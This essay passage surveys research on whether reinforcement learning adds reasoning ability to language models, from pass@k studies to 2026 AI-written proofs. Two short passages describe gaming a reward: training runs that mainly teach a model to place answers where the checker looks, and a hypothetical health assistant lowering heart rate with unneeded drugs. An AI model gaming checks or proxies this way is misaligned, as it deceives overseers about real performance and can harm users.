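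Chen and colleagues ran a better test, updating the model only on problems where none of the eight solutions was correct. The updates could only make wrong answers less likely, yet pass@256 on the harder benchmarks rose above the base model's. Their full method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, which is only three more problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks, pass@256 stayed within half a point of the base model's. These results are better evidence that developers can avoid the losses than that models gain much.

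In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) got a larger gain with help from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of the model's ability, trained it to imitate the teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then used GRPO. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The result fits Yue and colleagues' finding about imitation, since the teacher supplied solutions that the models had not found.

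### Selecting old methods and combining them

Experiments with artificial tasks give a clearer view because researchers control what the model knows beforehand. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained three versions of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards or both. All three began with about 80 per cent accuracy on short puzzles. After reinforcement learning on longer ones, the forward-only model levelled off at around 60 per cent and the backward-only model at around 50. The model that knew both methods reached at least 95 per cent, mainly by learning which to use, and no new method appeared.

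Other models have learned to combine skills in new ways. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) trained a model on chains of three operations and tested it on chains of four. Reinforcement learning on the three-step chains raised accuracy by 37.8 points, to 42.6 per cent, while training on single operations raised it by 10 points.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) suggests that both sides of the dispute are right, but about different models. If a model sometimes writes a complete solution, reinforcement learning makes such solutions more common. If it has all the necessary skills but rarely combines them, it may learn the combination through reinforcement learning. If it lacks a skill, someone usually has to teach it that skill first. In Qu's experiments, models that had mastered every separate skill still failed to improve when they never sampled a complete solution. A few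 examples of the combination were enough to get learning started.

*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Rulin Shao and colleagues, showed that gains in accuracy can be misleading. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, but random rewards raised it by 21.4 and rewards for wrong answers by 24.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random or incorrect rewards. Training seems to have brought out habits that Qwen already had, such as reasoning in code. Chen and colleagues add that some short training runs mainly teach a model to put its answer where the checker looks for it. Many studies in this dispute use Qwen2.5 models, so their results may not carry over to other model families.

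The distinction between new and existing answers is also less clear than it sounds. AlphaGo Zero's random starting network gave every legal move some probability, so in a sense it could already produce the later games, but finding one by chance would have taken more attempts than anyone could make. Training that raises a solution's probability from one in a billion to one in two creates a new ability in practice. The published experiments on small models mostly show much smaller increases. AlphaGo Zero achieved its large increase through many small steps, with search supplying better targets at each one.

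### Rewards measured in the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, propose that rewards should come from the consequences of an AI system's actions. They argue that when people score an answer before anyone acts on it, the system cannot discover ideas that those people would underrate. A health assistant could instead learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from exam results. Human feedback can also count if it describes what happened, as when someone reports how a cake tasted after eating it rather than judging the recipe.

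Many of these measurements are still proxies, however. An assistant could lower a user's resting heart rate with drugs the user does not need. Silver and Sutton suggest using feedback from users to adjust which measurements count, but this relies on human approval again, though in a slower and more informed form. Results also take longer to arrive. AlphaGo Zero finished millions of games in a few days, while a health plan may take months to show one result.

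Karpathy's later criticism goes further, because it applies to any learning from a final score. The Decoder reported that he called reward functions "super sus" in 2025. He still considered reinforcement learning better than imitation and expected its use to grow, but he hoped for new methods, including one in which a model would keep written lessons in its instructions instead of changing its weights. Like Silver and Sutton, he wanted models to train in environments where they act and see the results.

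Both men have since put some of this into practice. Silver left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build systems that learn from their own experience. In March 2026 Karpathy released *autoresearch*, in which a coding agent edits the training program of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model predicts held-out text better. Autoresearch measures this score directly, but uses it to select changes to the program and does not update the agent's own weights.

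### The proofs of 2026

By 2026 AI systems were solving problems that no person had solved. In January the AI system Aristotle started from an informal argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and produced a Lean proof of problem 728 on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes this as the first recognised case of an AI system autonomously solving an Erdős problem with no earlier solution in the literature.

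Much larger results followed. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, with a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s. This means that the permanent of a matrix, unlike the similar-looking determinant, has no efficient formula built from additions and multiplications. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that both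 proofs have versions in Lean.

These results show that systems built on language models can go beyond what people have done, but not that reinforcement learning made this possible. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites manuscripts and Lean proofs that OpenAI has released and one of its models wrote, but we cannot tell from a finished proof how the model was trained. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do about 100 years of work, and when a checker can pick out the one correct proof, a system can succeed even if its model is right only once in a million attempts. High pass@k may therefore be enough. Better pretraining may also have contributed. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the text-prediction error of OpenAI's base models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding four years.

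Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems but objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks. They argued that solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding, which is mathematicians' real goal.

Even a perfect proof checker would not answer this objection. Winning is the goal in Go, but Lean checks only whether a proof is correct, not whether it teaches anyone anything or opens up a new field. After Aristotle solved Erdős problem 728 with a proof that Lean accepted, the mathematician Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle again on that proof to get a simpler one, which became the basis of a written explanation for human readers.
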